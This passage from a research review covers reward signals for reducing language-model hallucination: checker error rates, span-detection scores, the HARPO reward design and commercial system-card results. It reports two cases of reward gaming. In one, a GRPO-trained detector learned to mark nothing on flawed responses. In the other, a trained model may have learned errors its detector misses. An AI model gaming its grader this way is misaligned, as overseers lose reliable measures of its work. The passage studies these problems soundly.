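Like VeriScore, the general-purpose models tend to flag too much. They catch most errors but also flag many faithful responses. Only 34% of the question-answering responses that Qwen3-32B flagged had an error, compared with 80% of the business descriptions it flagged. A larger share of flags will be right wherever errors are more common, so this gap doesn't mean the model judged descriptions better.

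Yin and colleagues use Qwen3-32B to check claims and GPT-4o to grade final answers. Binary RAR uses Qwen3-32B to check for contradictions. The models' error rates in these roles may differ from those above because the instructions differ. Yin and colleagues also have Qwen3-32B check one claim at a time, in a fixed format, which is probably easier than judging a whole response.

If 35% of the responses contained an error, Qwen3-32B would wrongly reject 39% of the faithful responses and accept 7% of those with errors. The trained detector would reject only 6% of the faithful responses but accept 28% of those with errors. By the formula given earlier for random errors, the average difference in binary reward between faithful responses and those with errors would shrink to 55% of its true size with Qwen3-32B and 65% with the trained detector. The trained detector gives the stronger signal, but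 more of its mistakes are false acceptances, which are more harmful than false rejections.

### Finding the exact words

Rewards for individual statements need a checker that can locate errors as well as detect them. In *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured this ability on RAGTruth, using an F1 score based on the character overlap between the text a model marked and the text people marked.

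A 14-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained for the task scored highest, at 58.3%, ahead of o3 (51.2%), GPT-5 (42.2%) and Qwen3-14B (33.7%). Human annotators had also marked 61% of the text it marked, and it found 56% of the text they marked. Some of the mismatch reflects different choices about where an error begins and ends, which matter less for a reward. Neither this paper nor *HARPO* tested GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model from September 2026, so better checkers may now exist.

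Training a detector with GRPO can also make it too lenient. Su and colleagues used the overlap score as the reward. The detector got the full reward on a faithful response by marking nothing, but on a flawed one it had to find the unsupported words. Marking nothing therefore received higher advantages on average, and the detector found less and less of the unsupported text as training continued.

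The researchers halved the advantages for faithful responses. A smaller reward for those responses would not have helped, because GRPO's normalisation removes differences in scale between groups. For the seven-billion-parameter detector, halving the advantages raised the share of annotated text found from 47.3% to 51.2%, but lowered the share of marked text that was correctly marked from 64.9% to 62.9%.

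### Rewarding the model with a trained detector

Yu and colleagues then used their detector to train other models to be faithful without losing writing quality. A response scores 1 if the detector marks nothing in it. Otherwise, its score is minus the share of its text that the detector marked. If all claims are equally long and the detector makes no mistakes, responses A to D score 1, −0.2, −0.8 and 1. Like a binary reward, this keeps a large gap between clean and flawed responses, but it also ranks the flawed ones.

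A and D tie again, so a second reward is needed to discourage short answers. Only responses with nothing marked can earn it, and the detector scores them by comparing their writing with a reference answer. The faithfulness part of the reward needs no reference answers, but the detector depends on human annotations.

The table gives results for Qwen3-4B. The first two columns show the percentage of responses with hallucinations, and higher is better in the last two.

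| Training | Summaries | Questions on several documents | Creative writing | General prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 3.3 | 17.0 | 11.2 |
| Faithfulness reward only | 0.7 | 1.0 | 9.7 | 5.3 |
| Writing reward only | 24.3 | 2.7 | 43.4 | 11.5 |
| Average of the two rewards | 3.7 | 0.9 | 28.8 | 5.6 |
| HARPO | 1.1 | 1.0 | 27.5 | 12.4 |

Rewarding faithfulness alone halved the score on general prompts and shortened the summaries. HARPO kept most of the gain in faithfulness without this loss, partly because its training starts mostly with creative writing and gradually moves to tasks with documents. When the two kinds of task were mixed at random throughout training, the rate for summaries was 4.1%.

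The detector that gave the reward also measured the hallucination rates, so the model may partly have learned to make errors that the detector misses. On RAGTruth, the detector missed 28% of the responses with errors. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also ran each experiment only once.

### Larger and commercial models

System cards, the reports developers publish about a new model's tests and risks, show mixed results on hallucination. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 improved markedly on Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic found Claude Opus 5 more accurate overall than Opus 4.8, but it states false facts slightly more often. Claude Mythos 5.1 declines fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 when answering from memory, and Anthropic reports that it therefore gives more right answers and more wrong ones.

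In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI attributes the model's better alignment partly to changes in grading during reinforcement learning. That statement covers the model's behaviour in general, not hallucination in particular. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune (2026) that the card does not always explain properly how OpenAI ran its evaluations. Successive commercial models also differ in many ways, so comparing them cannot show what a particular reward contributed.

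The evidence about specific rewards comes from much smaller experiments. Researchers who used reinforcement learning to reduce hallucination mostly trained models with three to eight billion parameters. The smallest had 0.6 billion and the largest had 30 billion. Amatya and colleagues retrained FLAME with 70 billion parameters, but FLAME learns from a fixed set of response pairs.

In the runs by Luo and colleagues, the larger models within each family gained more on the combined score with either reward. With Binary RAR, for example, the score changed by −0.9 points for Qwen3-4B, +0.1 for the 8B model and +1.0 for the 14B model. This is only weak evidence that size matters, because five models are too few to establish a trend.
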